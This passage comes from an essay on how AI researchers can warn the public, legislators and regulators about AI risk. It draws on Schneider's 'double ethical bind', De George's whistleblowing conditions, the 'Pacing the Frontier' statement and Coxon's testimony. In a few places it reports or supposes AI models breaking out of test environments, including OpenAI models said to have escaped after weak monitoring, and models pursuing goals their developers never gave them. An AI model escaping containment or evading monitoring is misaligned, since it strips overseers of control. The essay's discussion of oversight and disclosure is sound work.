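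A researcher doesn't have to weigh reach against distortion alone, because campaigners can talk about jobs and children, which moved people more than extinction did in Trippenbach and colleagues' tests, while the researcher sticks to their own field. This division of labour would protect much of the credibility that Leicht values, provided the researcher doesn't endorse everything the campaigners say.

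### Schneider's double ethical bind

Researchers who accept an interview still have to decide how much to leave out. In his 1988 editorial, Schneider described a "double ethical bind" in which scientists owe the public all their doubts and caveats, but most also want to prevent harm, which requires publicity. A 20-second television spot could reach 50 million Americans but left no time for hedged statements. Schneider had no formula for balancing honesty and effectiveness, but he argued that scientists who refuse to try leave the job to others, who may do it worse.

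Schneider repeated the idea to *Discover* magazine in 1989, and his critics' response was an extreme example of the problem. He began the passage with the duty to tell the whole truth, then described how the need for coverage leads scientists to "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. He said each scientist has to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and ended, "I hope that means being both."

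*Sorry Stephen* (Loder, 2010), a journalist's apology to Stephen Schneider, reproduces The Economist's version of his quotation. That version starts after the sentence about telling the whole truth and replaces the remark about a double ethical bind with an ellipsis. The economist Julian Simon went further in the newsletter of the American Physical Society in 1996, attributing to Schneider the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and *No grey areas in a green's world*, in Times Higher Education, calls it "a gross misquotation".

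Schneider answered in the same newsletter by printing the full passage and marking what Simon had quoted and what Simon had added, which he could do because a complete text existed. But the full text hadn't prevented the misquotation, even though Schneider had explained the context to Simon in a television debate months before. An AI researcher should expect critics to quote the most alarming half of a sentence and write sentences that remain true when quoted in part.

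Schneider's critics also left out his remedies. One was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. He compared the climate to a die with 120 faces, on which greenhouse gases were replacing some of the cold faces with warm ones. One hot summer can't show that the die is loaded, but a gambler would still want to know whether it is. Similarly, one escape from a test environment can't show that people will lose control of AI.

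Metaphors can also overstate what researchers know. The New York Times essay that compared AI to a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing conveyed both urgency and uncertainty, but it made a guess sound like an engineer's calculation. Schneider urged scientists to make clear which of their probabilities are subjective, and to keep "what can happen" separate from "what to do", which is a question of values.

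His other remedy was to write at different lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who hears the short version can look up the caveats. This works only for people who look them up, and most television viewers won't.

A fair objection to the bind is that it makes honesty sound like something to trade. Researchers can leave out detail without giving a false impression, and caveats may reduce coverage less than Schneider assumed. In the press-release trials, cautious wording didn't reduce coverage, although those releases described finished health studies. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, also describes the opposite pressure, a "reverse double ethical bind" in which scientists play down the worst cases because they think frightened people give up. Coxon similarly accused senior AI researchers of toning down their fears for the press.

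### De George's conditions

The philosopher Richard De George proposed a rule of thumb for engineers who discover that their company's product is unsafe. According to the text in Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, they are morally permitted to go public if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors;
3. their superiors haven't dealt with the problem, and they have tried every other channel in the company, including the board.

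They are obliged to go public only if, in addition:

4. they have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer;
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

De George had products like cars in mind, and some of his conditions fit AI badly. A researcher can rarely say that a model *will* cause a catastrophe, although Price's argument suggests that a small chance of an enormous loss should count as serious. Going through every internal channel could take longer than the company needs to release the model. It also makes little sense if the danger comes from competition between companies, which no single board can end.

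Edward Song argues in *Pre-emptive Anonymous Whistleblowing* that people are morally required to blow the whistle when the stakes are high enough. If so, De George's fifth condition, which requires strong evidence that publicity will work, looks too strict. Hardly anyone can have such evidence in advance, and even a modest chance of preventing mass death seems worth a good deal. But high stakes don't make a warning more convincing. A researcher without documents may have a duty to speak but nothing that an official can act on.

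### A researcher with documents of a specific danger

Suppose a researcher has test results showing that a new model can break out of its test environment, and an email in which a manager refuses to delay the release. De George would have the researcher go to more senior managers and then to the board. This is also the quickest way to get the problem fixed, because the company's own engineers can fix it.

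If the company does nothing, the next step is to tell an official with power over it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert review that preceded SB 53, notes that whistleblower laws tend to protect only people who report on covered topics and follow the established procedure. A researcher who posts the documents on X first may lose that protection and may show attackers how the escape works.

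A large audience adds little in this case, because one regulator who understands the results can do more than a million viewers who can't fix the problem. Publicity becomes useful if the regulator fails to act, and the researcher can then describe the danger without publishing the method.

A public joint letter would be risky if only a handful of people have seen the results, because the employer could easily work out who was behind it. Two or three of them could still sign the private report together, which would make it harder to dismiss as one person's grievance. The report should open with a page that explains what the test did, what happened, who already knows and what would fix it. A lawyer can advise on which documents the researcher may keep or hand over.

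A test result is easier to corroborate than any forecast, because someone else can repeat the test. An outside evaluator the company has already invited would be a good choice. After the dispute over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR, a researcher would be wise to get written permission before talking to the evaluator.

### A researcher with a general forecast

Coxon had a forecast but no documents, and his managers could do little about a race between companies. Legislators and the public are therefore a more sensible audience for a warning like his, and reach matters much more.

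Researchers can issue a joint statement instead of speaking alone, as lab employees did in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier*. Its central request, for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, fits into one sentence, which Willison (2026) quotes. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the tools were for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The headline's phrase, "AI slowdown plan", omits that condition but stays fairly close to the request.

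Joint statements also let people choose how much risk to take. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list from the first day, which has 1,134 signatories. Of these, 267 (almost a quarter) were anonymous, and 70 added comments. Anonymity protects people, but anonymous signatures carry less weight because readers can't check who signed.

Researchers who sign a statement together can still be accused of hype. O'Callahan (2026), a signatory, complains in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that some people always suspect a wish for regulatory capture or a sales pitch. He answers that every signatory he knows is sincere, but that won't persuade anyone who doesn't know them. Disclosing financial interests is a better answer because others can check the disclosure. Coxon could tell Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he should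 have mentioned his OpenAI shares at the same time.

The statement may have had more influence than its modest coverage suggests. On 4 September, four days before Coxon's thread, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development. Their letter, on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), uses the phrase "pace the frontier", which makes a connection to the statement likely. But the letter is not binding, and the lawmakers already cared about AI safety.

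A forecaster needs a written sentence before the first interview that keeps the probability, the time span and the condition close to the frightening part, so that an editor can't easily cut them. The forecaster could say, "I'd guess there's a one in ten chance that AI kills most of us within ten years if companies keep racing." Listeners can tell from the word "guess" that the number isn't a measurement. The researcher can give the reasoning in a one-page explanation and a longer paper, as Schneider recommended, and link to both from the first post.

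Colleagues can corroborate a forecast only by giving their own opinions, and those opinions are stronger evidence if they are independent. Coxon's colleagues replied after seeing his claim and, in some cases, each other's replies. A researcher could instead ask ten colleagues to write down a probability and a date privately, then publish the whole range. This would also show whether they really agree.

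Publicity can then give a researcher access to officials, as it did for Coxon. On 5 October he told the New York City Council that leading companies don't know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals their developers never gave them. The Jamaica Observer reported this under the headline *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026), which makes a broader claim and, by calling him a whistleblower, suggests he had exposed a secret. Legislators hear the full argument when a researcher testifies, but the public still gets a reporter's version of it.

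### A researcher whose report nobody acted on

Months before OpenAI's models escaped, two employees emailed senior executives to say the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The New York Times, which saw the emails, reported the story in late September, and The Straits Times also ran it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

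The emails were internal, but they show that a written report can still be useful after officials or managers ignore it. Reporters could use them to establish what executives knew, and when, without relying on anyone's memory. The story was also about a decision and its consequences, so reporters did not have to predict anything about superintelligence to write it. But it came out after the break-ins, too late to prevent them. It is hard to say whether an earlier story would have helped, since a complaint about monitoring might have attracted little interest before anything had gone wrong.

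A researcher who gets no answer should first find out whether anyone has read the report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, received about 25,000 tips in 2024. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sort them, which would mean at least 500 tips each. An AI office could face the same problem, so a short second message that names the model, the danger and the release date may work better than a longer version of the first.

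It also helps to set a deadline from the start, as European whistleblower law does for the authorities. California's SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press, so a researcher there could try another authority that the law covers before taking the larger risk of going to a reporter.

Most well-known whistleblowers eventually report outside their organisation. Beri and Baker took a random sample of 30 cases from public lists, dating from 1978 to 2020. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last one outside it. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent.

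These figures can't show that going outside works better, because the lists contain famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. They would leave out anyone whose manager quietly fixed the problem and anyone whom both the regulator and the newspapers ignored.

When the researcher goes public, the company's failure to act becomes part of the story. Reporters can check it, and colleagues can confirm that the report existed without revealing anything technical. But the article can easily end up covering the quarrel over who ignored whom instead of the danger. The researcher can reduce that risk by giving reporters a short list of when the report was sent and to whom, and one sentence on what could still go wrong and what the company should do about it. If the company has already fixed the fault, the researcher should tell reporters that too.
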